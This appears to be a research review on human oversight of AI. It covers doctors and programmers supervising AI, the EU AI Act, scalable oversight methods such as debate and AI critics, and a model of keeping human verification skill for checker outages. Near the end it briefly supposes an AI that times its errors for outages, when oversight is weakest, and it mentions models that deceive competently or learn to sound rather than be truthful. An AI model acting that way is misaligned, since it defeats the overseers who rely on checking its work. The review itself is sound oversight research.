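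GPT-4 alone also outscored the doctors who used it in the trial of written cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes that trial and two later ones, and doctors working with a language model did not clearly beat the model alone in any of the three. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, draw the same lesson from a meta-analysis of older experiments, in which people combined with AI often did worse than the better of the two alone. They add that the experiments differed widely and mostly used simpler systems than today's. According to Medical Economics, some doctors now argue that human oversight could make AI-assisted care worse for patients.

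This is a serious argument against having a person approve every decision when the AI is reliably more accurate. It is weaker when some errors matter much more than others. The 31 answers that the doctors saved might have included the dangerous ones, and a count of right answers on exam questions doesn't show whether they did. The argument also has little bearing on auditing, where the expert does not have to overrule decisions on the spot.

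Oversight worked better in a randomized trial of AMIE, a medical language model. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations, or made-up statements, in 6.5% of the model's responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model identified most of these, and together they and the model made fewer errors overall. One hallucination was a heart scan finding that the scan's report did not mention. A careful reader can catch that by comparing two documents, which takes less expertise than noticing that a plausible diagnosis is wrong. This may partly explain why the cardiologists did well.

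### Reviewing code that agents write

Programmers are probably the largest group of skilled workers who now supervise AI every day. A colleague normally reviews each proposed set of edits to a program, called a "pull request", before it takes effect. AI agents now write many of these edits.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing an agent when they configure it and plan the task, and keep checking as it works, using mostly improvised practices. Mitchell and colleagues report from interviews that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests (small automatic checks of individual parts). They feel distant from the code they have to review, and so find even simple problems hard to fix. They also rely on agents too much when the programming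 language is new to them, much as doctors do outside their specialty.

Developers know about these risks. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper proposing a new way to control agents, includes a survey of 21 users, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 worried about losing their understanding of the code. Even so, 11 wanted the agent to check in with them only at key milestones.

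Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53. This study is the source of the "paradox of supervision". According to *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a set of notes on the study, staff said they used Claude in 60% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. The survey is good evidence that skilled people fear the paradox, but Anthropic didn't test whether their skills had declined.

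Skilled reviewers also need time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied a company that had set its developers a target of doubling their output. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to about 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, so reviewing had not sped up to match the writing. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes by the same author in the same month. Late in the study, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval instead of human review.

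The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, which is mildly reassuring if the worry is that more bugs got through. But someone has to notice what is wrong with a change before undoing it, and a flaw that makes a program harder to maintain or opens it to attack might go unnoticed for years.

A wider sample shows the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. People reviewed about 80% of those that AI had not written. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors caused it. Among contributors the study classes as operators of fleets of agents, the review rate fell from roughly 50% in early 2024 to below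 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of code, including human-written code. Even if a company in this position hired more experts, they could still have too little time for each change.

### What European law presumes

The European Union's AI Act relies on competent people to catch the errors of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, though the trial in Pakistan suggests that awareness is not enough to prevent it. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

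These duties have not yet begun. The EU postponed them when it amended the Act in July 2026, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they would still be competent if part of the system were unavailable. An employer could meet the requirement when it appoints a highly qualified radiologist in 2028, and these two articles set no interval after which it must test her again. This gap may not matter much until people who trained with AI replace the overseers who learned their work before it.

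### Does mandatory oversight do harm?

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can be harmful as well as ineffective. He examined 41 policies that call for it and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. The requirement then makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets the agency and the vendor shift blame to the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes. Green wanted agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate, and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt one. The public should then have a chance to review that case.

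Imperfect oversight can catch some errors, as when Chanda's doctors caught a third of CORA's. But Green objects that an organization that believes the oversight works may adopt a system it would otherwise reject. Suppose an agency rejects any system that makes more than 5 wrong decisions in 100, and is considering one that makes 12. If it assumes that its staff will catch most of the errors, it adopts the system. If they catch only a third, 8 wrong decisions in 100 remain, and the agency would have done better to reject it.

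Van de Sande and two co-authors offer a more constructive reply. As Duke University's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarizes it, they hold that a doctor can be an effective safeguard with knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Green could accept this, since an employer can check whether its overseers meet these conditions. The programmers in He's study did not have enough time. The main remaining dispute is whether an employer must prove that its oversight works before it uses the system. Green seems right that meeting the Act's requirement of a competent overseer does not prove this.

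Mitchell and colleagues go further, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" through approval fatigue and lost practice. They add that developers often train AI systems on users' approval, so if tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the systems may learn to produce more of them, making errors even harder to spot. They present this loop as a possibility and have no experiment demonstrating it.

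The evidence is better for the loss of attention than for the loss of skill. Developers report approval fatigue, which fits the findings of vigilance research from long before AI. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on the Polish colonoscopy study, which found a decline whose cause is uncertain, and on a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Margondai and colleagues note that the essay study had only 54 participants and that other researchers have since published a critique of its analysis.

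Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections.

- People may adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for habits to catch up. This may be true, but nobody has followed overseers for long enough to know.
- Better explanations and records of what the agent did may solve the problem. They agree in part, but warn that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, as CORA's citations seem to have done.
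- Better-aligned AI may make oversight unnecessary. They reply that no one has demonstrated such systems, and that the law requires oversight now.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers record their own view before seeing the AI's. Chanda's doctors did this and 17 of 48 still gave in to the AI, though more might have done so if they had seen its view first. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person who checks an AI's work should not benefit from approving it, and that employers should stop rewarding volume of output. In software, the person who starts an agent is often the first to review its work, and has good reason to want the change approved.

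## Can AI help people oversee work they could not do themselves?

An employer that is short of experts could have ordinary staff check one AI system's work with the help of another. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods, most of them using AI assistance, that aim to let people judge AI work they could not judge alone. If these methods worked well, a shortage of experts would matter much less. Experiments so far show that AI can help people find flaws they can confirm once they know where to look. There is much less evidence that it can make up for not understanding the subject.

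AI companies want such methods for training models as well as for checking finished work. They typically have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the model to produce more highly rated ones, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that if raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible false one, this procedure trains the model to sound truthful rather than be truthful.

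### Putting the model between a novice and an expert

Scalable oversight is hard to test because if nobody can judge the AI's work, nobody can tell whether an oversight method succeeded. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a workaround called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable results from the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts mark the results only once the non-experts think they have succeeded.

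*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) explains the design with an example from Cotra. People with no medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical books. Clinicians then review the result. The model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also on a lot of outdated and debunked research.

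The non-experts are in the position that everyone would be in if AI surpassed the best experts. Researchers want a method that would work the first time in that situation, with no expert to mark the results, but they need experts to test it now. Their conclusion that the method can work without experts holds only if a method that works on a model slightly worse than the experts also works on a model better than them, and the experiment cannot test that.

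Researchers also need experts who still outperform the model, and such experts are becoming harder to find. Margondai and colleagues describe a set of graduate-level science questions on which specialists with PhD-level training scored 65% in late 2023, while the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, models were outscoring the specialists.

### Asking the model questions

Bowman's team ran a simplified version of the test, using questions with known answers in place of expert markers. Five people answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, many of them on specialist subjects. Five others answered 100 questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Both groups could question an AI assistant however they liked. They then answered 100 different questions without it.

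| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Combined vote of four people with the AI | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The participants learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked about each possible answer in a new conversation and compared the replies for inconsistencies.

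The experiment had only ten participants, and they saw the correct answer after each question, which an overseer of a superhuman AI never would. The results also exclude one person from each group who did too well without help. These two scored 84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories, higher than the others averaged with the AI. Excluding them makes sense in this design, which requires people who know less than the model, but an employer hiring overseers would be very interested in those two.

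The gain may also have little to do with oversight. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that participants were less likely to answer an exam question correctly if they had more than one exchange with the assistant about it. Participants may have talked longer about harder questions, but Recchia's team suggests that they did well by answering the questions they knew and accepting the AI's answer on the rest.

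A rough calculation supports this. Each exam question had four possible answers, so a person who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score 57%, as the participants did alone. The AI also scored 57% when the researchers simply asked it each question. If the person accepted the AI's answer whenever they did not know, and the AI was right on 57% of those questions too, they would score about 76%. The participants scored 75% with the AI. The AI was probably weaker on the questions that people found hard, so the match is partly luck. Still, most of the gain could have come from combining what the person and the AI each knew, without anyone judging whether the AI was right.

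Pooling stops helping once the model knows nearly everything the person knows. Margondai and colleagues cite a report that leading models now score over 90% on the same exam benchmark, so people like Bowman's participants would have little to add.

### Written critiques

An AI can also help by criticizing a piece of work and leaving a person to decide which criticisms are right, because confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it. A reader who is told that a carry was missed in the third line of a long addition can check that line in seconds.

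In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) had people look for flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Reviewers who also saw eight criticisms written by a model found about 50% more flaws than reviewers working alone. Those extra flaws might not have been real, so the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the subtle flaw they had planted in each. Reviewers found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the model's help. The share of their criticisms that were valid was about the same either way.

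The reviewers still missed more than half of the planted flaws, although they had the source text. The researchers had told them to read only as much of it as they needed, so the AI probably helped mostly by pointing to passages they had skipped. Saunders's team also found signs that a model can rate an answer as flawed but be unable to state the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap. Reviewers who rely on written criticisms get no help with those flaws.

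OpenAI later tried the method on code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 to criticize code written by ChatGPT. To produce training material, contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the same code, knowing which bug a good critique should mention.

The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code alone. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made naturally, raters preferred the AI's critique to a contractor's in 63% of cases. In a separate test, the critic looked for problems in answers, most of them not involving code, that one person had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a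 second person who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without a critique, a second person rated such answers that poorly 6% of the time.

Contractors who started from the AI's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working without it. They found about as many bugs as the AI alone but reported fewer that did not exist. Their main contribution was therefore to throw out false alarms, which requires knowing enough to see that the code is fine.

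McAleese and colleagues give three reasons why the contractors did worse than the AI. The most important was that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, followed by gaps in their knowledge (of particular code libraries, for example) and the difficulty of the bugs. If that order is right, critiques help more when reviewers lack time than when they lack knowledge. They might help the company that He studied, where developers were producing code faster than their colleagues could read it.

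The study used short pieces of code, while real faults can depend on several files. The critic quite often reported bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues also say that some people could surely outperform the critic, since they compared it with typical contractors rather than the best programmers they could find. Today's critics are presumably much better than one from 2024, but AI agents now write much longer programs for them to check.

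### Debate before a judge who knows less

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 having two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Training would reward each system for convincing the judge, so exposing the other's false claims would help it win. Debate should therefore favor the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

Michael and colleagues tested this using human debaters in place of future AI systems. Their 19 participants, including 12 students from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. Each question was about a science fiction story that the debaters had read but the judge had not. Debaters could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time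 and the wrong answer the other half.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 sessions with one adviser, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4. A lone adviser who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers. Judges were right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after questioning one adviser. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges had less need for an opponent. Michael and colleagues expect debate to become more useful as AI systems get better at arguing, but they could not show this with their AI data.

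The judges varied a lot in accuracy. The best two judged 36 human debates between them and were right in every one, and everyone in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Judges who went wrong had often missed a clear argument by the honest debater, or ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other. This suggests that even a good method depends on the skill of the judges. They did not need expertise in the subject, though, because the debates contained everything they had to know about the stories.

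That is also the main reason to doubt that the result applies to specialist work. The debaters' only advantage was having read the story. The judge could understand any sentence of it, so one genuine quotation might settle the question. A person without medical training might not understand the decisive sentence of a medical paper, and even Chanda's doctors misread genuine citations as support for wrong answers.

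Two later studies, both from 2024, used AI models to test debate on a larger scale. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with a single adviser when it was a stronger model, which made the judges less accurate, according to Recchia and colleagues. With two debaters, judges were more accurate when the arguments were stronger, as McAleese and colleagues report. Khan's results therefore support giving the adviser an opponent.

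Kenton and colleagues used weak language models as judges. In one version of the experiment, the AI chose which answer to defend, as it would in real use, rather than being assigned the wrong one half the time. Recchia and colleagues report that debate then had no consistent advantage over hearing only the AI's own argument. Judges did better with debate when the AI had chosen the wrong answer but worse when it had chosen the right one. If an AI is usually right, a persuasive opponent will sometimes convince the judge to reject a correct answer.

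### When assisted people do no better than the AI

An oversight method should at least work better than accepting whatever the AI says. Recchia and colleagues tested two simple methods on people in 2025, and neither met that standard.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), each with two possible answers. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. They were right 55% of the time before talking to it and 71% afterwards, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This made no significant difference overall, but it helped when the AI was wrong.

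The researchers chose the questions so that the AI was wrong on exactly one of each person's four, or 192 cases in all. Participants reached the right answer in 72 of these (38%), below the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72, the AI gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that makes consistent mistakes or deceives people competently.

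The second experiment gave people much more time and let them use the internet. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on the same kinds of subject, with about 20 minutes of research per question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also received a list GPT-4 had written of points to check in its answer. The group with the list was right 73% of the time, the group without it 74%, and GPT-4's own answers 75%.

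After doing their own research, participants became more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. They seem to have taken support for any part of its reasoning as support for its conclusion. Specialists who reviewed the lists thought only about 40% of the suggested points would lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have helped. The second wave of participants received a bonus for correct answers, but their confidence in wrong answers still rose.

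Ten other people did the same research without seeing the AI's answers and were right 73% of the time, as often as the people who saw them. Two of the ten were right 90% and 88% of the time, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers did not assign them randomly. Still, the AI's answers seem to have moved people toward the AI's own level of accuracy, regardless of how well they would have done alone.

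Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any method had helped human judges more than showing them a leading model's answer and argument. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) reports a more hopeful result. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they judged debates (p = 0.028). The 41% is the accuracy of their own beliefs beforehand, so the gain does not show whether debate beat accepting the AI's answer. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but the p-value for that gain was 1.0, so it provides no evidence that the benefit carried over.

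Many debate experiments, including Kenton's, use weak AI models as judges in place of people. If people learn from debates that do not help weak models, those experiments may underestimate how much debate helps people. They could also overestimate it, because people can get tired or fail to read everything and models don't.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines debate as a way to produce the ratings that AI companies train on, rather than as a way to help a person. It also summarizes a 2025 study in which Engels and colleagues compared four kinds of contest between an overseer and a stronger system. Debate worked best for a given gap in ability, but every method succeeded less often as the gap grew. Recchia and colleagues add that more capable judges did better in that study's debates, though perhaps only because they already knew more of the answers.

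Companies may be using some of these ideas privately, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Each of these methods ends with a person weighing an argument. In mathematics, a computer can do much of this work. A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, such as Lean, in which each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A program then checks every step. If it accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true, no matter who wrote the proof, how persuasive it sounds or how few people understand it.

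The program does not check that the formal theorem matches what its author meant. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might write it formally as "for every even number n above 2, there are numbers p and q such that, if p and q are both prime, then p + q = n". This looks right, but anyone can prove it by choosing p = 4. Since 4 is not prime, the "if" condition is false, and by the rules of logic that makes the whole "if" statement true for any n. The computer would accept this proof, although it does not prove Goldbach's conjecture. The correct version requires that p and q are both prime *and* add up to n.

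Someone with a little training in logic would catch that mistake. But in research mathematics, a statement may depend on many layers of definitions, and an error in any of them could have the same effect, so whoever checks it has to know the field.

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, 2026). To check a result with a complete Lean proof, a mathematician needs to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the claim in the manuscript, which should take far less time than checking a long proof. OpenAI acknowledged that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. Specialists, who may be few in each subject, will have to check those by hand.

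Programmers can also prove that a program meets a formal specification. But if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list would pass, because an empty list is never out of order. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. Nobody knows how to write a complete specification for a diagnosis or a contract, so a formal proof is of little use there.

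### What experts would still have to do

All of these methods need someone to set the question, though this is easiest to see in mathematics. In 13% of the debates that Michael's judges got wrong, the question rested on a false assumption or the supposedly correct answer was plainly wrong, which no judge could have fixed by listening more carefully. In ordinary use, the person asking may be the one who has misunderstood, and asking a good question about a subject takes some knowledge of it.

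Experts also have to supply correct answers. Bowman's questions came with an answer key, and in Recchia's study specialists wrote or adapted the questions and verified the answers. The OpenAI critic needed known bugs for training as well as evaluation. Critics trained only on code without inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect that raters who had no known bug to look for disagreed too much about which critiques were good.

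An answer key can be wrong, and it goes out of date as models improve. Margondai and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of the questions in the exam benchmark Bowman used contain errors. Researchers will need harder questions to test oversight of better models, and only the best people in a field can write them and be sure of the answers. Sometimes researchers can instead learn the answer from events, as when a biopsy confirms or refutes a diagnosis.

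Experts also have to settle disputes. If a critic reports a bug and the AI that wrote the code defends its work, someone has to decide which is right. Most disputes may be easy for anyone who can read code, but the hard ones will go to someone who could have found the bug alone, given enough time.

The hardest errors to handle are those that both the AI assistant and the person it assists miss. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, of which a reviewer would miss 30 and an AI critic 20. If the two miss errors independently, about 6 get past both. If the critic misses only errors that the reviewer would also miss, 20 get past both. An employer cannot tell which case applies from the average number of errors each finds alone.

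An AI critic is more likely to share the blind spots of the system it checks when the two are similar. Saunders's team trained a single model both to write summaries and to criticize them, so that the critic would know whatever the writer knew, but such a critic will not point out mistakes that the model cannot recognize. Critics from another company might help, although companies train their models on much of the same material. The person overseeing the AI can also come to share its blind spots, as Recchia's freelancers did when their own research made them more confident in its wrong answers.

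These results suggest that oversight will need fewer but better experts. If a critic reads everything, one expert could probably cover more work by judging the problems the critic reports and checking a sample of the work it passes. Nobody has measured how many fewer experts would be needed, because the people in these trials were mostly contractors, students and freelancers. The remaining experts would spend more of their time on hard cases and would have to manage without the critic when it is unavailable.

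It is unclear where the better experts would come from. Gan and Gan point out that experiments such as Bowman's treat people's ability as fixed, but AI assistance also changes how much practice people get.

An employer would also struggle to identify the best overseers from their work with AI. In Recchia's second experiment, individual scores had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points among the ten people who worked without AI, but only 4 to 6 points among those who saw its answers.

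## How much human skill must be kept for when an automated checker fails?

Experts who rely on an AI critic will sometimes have to work without it, because the service is down or because the work has changed in ways nobody tested the critic on. Gan and Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University and a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, modeled how much skill the experts would need. They call people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the usual checker "verification capacity". Their percentages come from simulations with invented inputs, so they illustrate how the quantities affect one another but don't measure how often any real organization misses errors.

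### Hits, false alarms and d′

A reviewer who flags everything catches every error, so the share of errors caught means little by itself. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, also counts false alarms. The hit rate is the share of faulty cases that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that she flags. Together they give d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well she separates faulty cases from sound ones:

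d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. Someone who guesses flags faulty and sound cases at the same rate, so their d′ is zero.

Suppose reviewers catch 50% of errors without the checker and flag 5% of sound cases. Their sensitivity, d′, is 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. With the checker they catch 91.1% at the same false-alarm rate, and d′ rises to 1.348 + 1.645 = 2.993. If the reviewers' evidence and the checker's are independent, the squares of their d′ values add up. The reviewers then contribute 2.71 of the combined 8.96, and the checker contributes the other 6.25.

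In the model, people without special training already score 0.25, enough to catch about 13% of errors. Gan and Gan call the remaining 2.46 capability. Catching 90% of errors without the checker would take a capability of 8.31, more than three times as much.

### Why a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

Gan and Gan's simulation compares three organizations that differ only in how good their checker is. Each organization repeatedly decides how much to spend on training and how much routine work to leave to people as practice. Staff lose 15% of their capability each period unless they renew it, and managers foresee this loss. The organization pays for all the harm from missed errors.

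| Checker | Capability the staff keep | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organization with the best checker keeps the least skill because skill adds little while the checker works. Raising its staff's capability from 0.48 to 5.12 would lift detection from 99.3% to about 99.9%. With the weakest checker, the same improvement would lift detection from about 53% to 87%. The organizations start retraining as soon as their checkers fail, so the gap between them narrows to about 6 points after ten periods.

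The managers with the best checker are acting reasonably. Over a long history of working periods and outages, their organization misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest checker. But during outages their organization misses more, 41.3% compared with 23.0%.

An organization can have both a good checker and a decent reserve of human skill. Gan and Gan calculated the cost of always keeping enough skill to catch at least half of the errors during an outage. With the best checker, this raises the total cost of errors and upkeep by about 15%, from 0.70 to 0.81 per period in the model's units. The other two organizations would meet the standard at no extra cost, but their totals are 1.20 and 1.84. With these inputs, adopting the best checker and paying for a reserve is much cheaper than keeping a worse checker to exercise people's skills. But an organization that only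 minimizes its expected costs will not pay for that reserve, so a regulator or a client would have to require it.

An organization keeps even less human skill in reserve if it bears only part of the harm, as many employers do. If it bears 30%, the organization with the intermediate checker catches 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

### Average availability hides long outages

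Two checkers that are each out of service 20% of the time can need very different reserves, depending on how long their outages last. If outages occur independently in each period, they last 1.25 periods on average. In the simulation, outages tend to persist, lasting about eight periods between working spells of about 33.

Persistent outages also change when skill is worth building. Compared with scattered outages, they make a first unit of skill worth about 20% less to the organization while the checker works, because an outage is unlikely soon, and about 78% more once the checker has failed. The organization therefore has the strongest reason to train people after the checker fails, when it is too late for training to help with the first decisions of the outage.

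These calculations assume that errors arrive at the same rate during an outage as at other times. They may arrive faster, for example if a software update both introduces bugs and disables the tool that looks for them. An organization that assumed equal rates when minimizing its expected costs would then keep too small a reserve.

### Why a promise to retrain is not a reserve

Training that starts when the checker fails takes time to help, so people need enough skill beforehand to do the work in the meantime. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10% of their capability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If the work requires a capability of 1 and people start with exactly 1, their capability falls to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729 over the next three periods. To still have 1 in the last of those periods, they must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372.

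If a share q of capability survives each period and new training takes L periods to add any, the starting stock must be the requirement divided by q^(L−1). For a profession that takes ten years to train, with the same 10% loss each year, that is 1/0.9⁹, or about 2.58 times the requirement. To be able to catch 50% of errors without AI throughout those ten years, at a 5% false-alarm rate, its members would have to catch about 82% at the start. If they started at 50%, they would catch about 29% in the tenth year.

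These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the yearly loss of experts in any profession that oversees AI. The starting stock needed depends heavily on that rate and on how many people are already in training. The table shows this stock as a multiple of the requirement if training takes ten years.

| Capability lost per year | No trainees on the way | Trainees replace half of the loss | Trainees replace all of it |
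|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.59 | 1.29 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.58 | 1.79 | 1 |
| 15% | 4.32 | 2.66 | 1 |

A profession that has stopped hiring beginners needs a large surplus of skill, while one with a full set of trainees needs none. Cutting junior hiring therefore immediately increases the surplus a profession needs, years before it reduces the number of experts.

The formula is too strict if people regain skill by checking work manually during the outage, or if half-trained people can already catch some errors. It also measures how well people judge each case but not how many cases they can check, so a profession that lost half its members could pass this test and still leave half of the work unchecked.

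### Can a checker substitute for human skill?

The prediction that a better checker weakens the reserve of human skill depends on two assumptions. The first is that skill catches fewer extra errors when the checker is better. The second is that people's evidence is independent of the checker's and people make full use of both, so that the squares of their d′ values (how well each distinguishes errors from correct work) add up. Gan and Gan show that the first assumption follows from the arithmetic of detection when the false-alarm rate is above about 2.3%. At lower rates, a better checker can make skill more valuable, but only while people and the checker together catch fewer than half of the errors.

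*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) assumes that skill matters only when the AI fails. Under that assumption, the prediction would not follow. The firm in the model concentrates practice on its least skilled workers, who have the most room to improve.

*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025) provides figures that can test the assumptions. Seventeen radiologists in Singapore read 500 mammograms, half showing cancer, first without AI and then, after a month's break, with it. The d′² values below come from applying the formula to each group's average rates.

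| Readers | Cancers caught without AI | With AI | d′² without AI | d′² with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior residents | 56.9% | 61.6% | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Senior residents | 55.4% | 64.1% | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| Consultants | 68.5% | 70.5% | 5.0 | 5.9 |

AI raised d′² by about 1 at every level of experience, which fits the assumption that the squares add. With AI, the consultants' lead over the junior residents in cancers caught shrank from 11.6 points to 8.9, as expected under substitution. However, there were only four consultants, and their gain could be due to chance.

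However, the AI's accuracy alone corresponds to a d′² of about 4.4, so the radiologists gained only about a quarter of what a fully independent checker could have added. They may have seen most of the same signs as the AI, or ignored its good advice. Other experiments suggest that people often use such aids badly. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 people did a detection task with or without an aid, and those with the most reliable aid fell furthest short of the best possible use of it.

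The evidence on who gains from an automated aid is mixed. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that an aid improved detection by novices but not by certified airport screeners, which is consistent with the aid substituting for skill. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, a study of 140 radiologists, found that experience did not reliably predict who benefited. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, people matched faces with help from a system that was right 95% of the time. Those who equaled or beat the system had been more accurate than the other participants when working without it (86% against 79%), so skill may help people judge when to trust a good aid.

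Experience also helped the radiologists in Dratsch's study far more when the suggestions were wrong than when they were right. Substitution therefore seems a fair approximation for routine cases, but the model probably understates the value of skill when a checker is giving wrong answers and nobody has noticed. The model covers only recognized outages and leaves out automation bias, undetectable errors, and an AI that chooses when to make its errors. Such an AI would wait for an outage, when the organization with the best checker misses 78.5% of errors.

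The reserve formula does not depend on substitution. It needs only a required level of skill, a rate of loss and a training time.

### Measuring the reserve with planted errors

Real errors are often too rare to test people on, so Gan and Gan propose planting known errors in work that experts have already verified. An organization would first decide which kind of error matters and how many false alarms it can accept, then run three tests on new cases.

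- Reviewers judge the cases without the checker. Their d′² shows how much skill the organization has in reserve.
- Reviewers judge similar cases with the checker. The increase in d′² shows what the checker adds for them.
- The checker judges the cases alone. If it could add much more than it does, either people are not using its evidence or the two overlap.

Repeating the tests and recording people's practice and training would make it possible to estimate how fast skill fades and how much practice preserves it. A drop in the checker's score on recent work would show that it had silently stopped working well. Tests given after an outage begins would come too late to measure how much skill people had kept for it.

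The tests need many cases. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25. That is precise enough to distinguish reviewers who catch 50% of errors from those who catch 90%, but not to detect a 15% loss of capability over one period. A standard power calculation suggests that detecting that loss would take roughly 7,000 cases of each kind per test, or about 70 reviewers judging 100 of each. After five periods without practice, about 500 of each would be enough to detect the accumulated loss.

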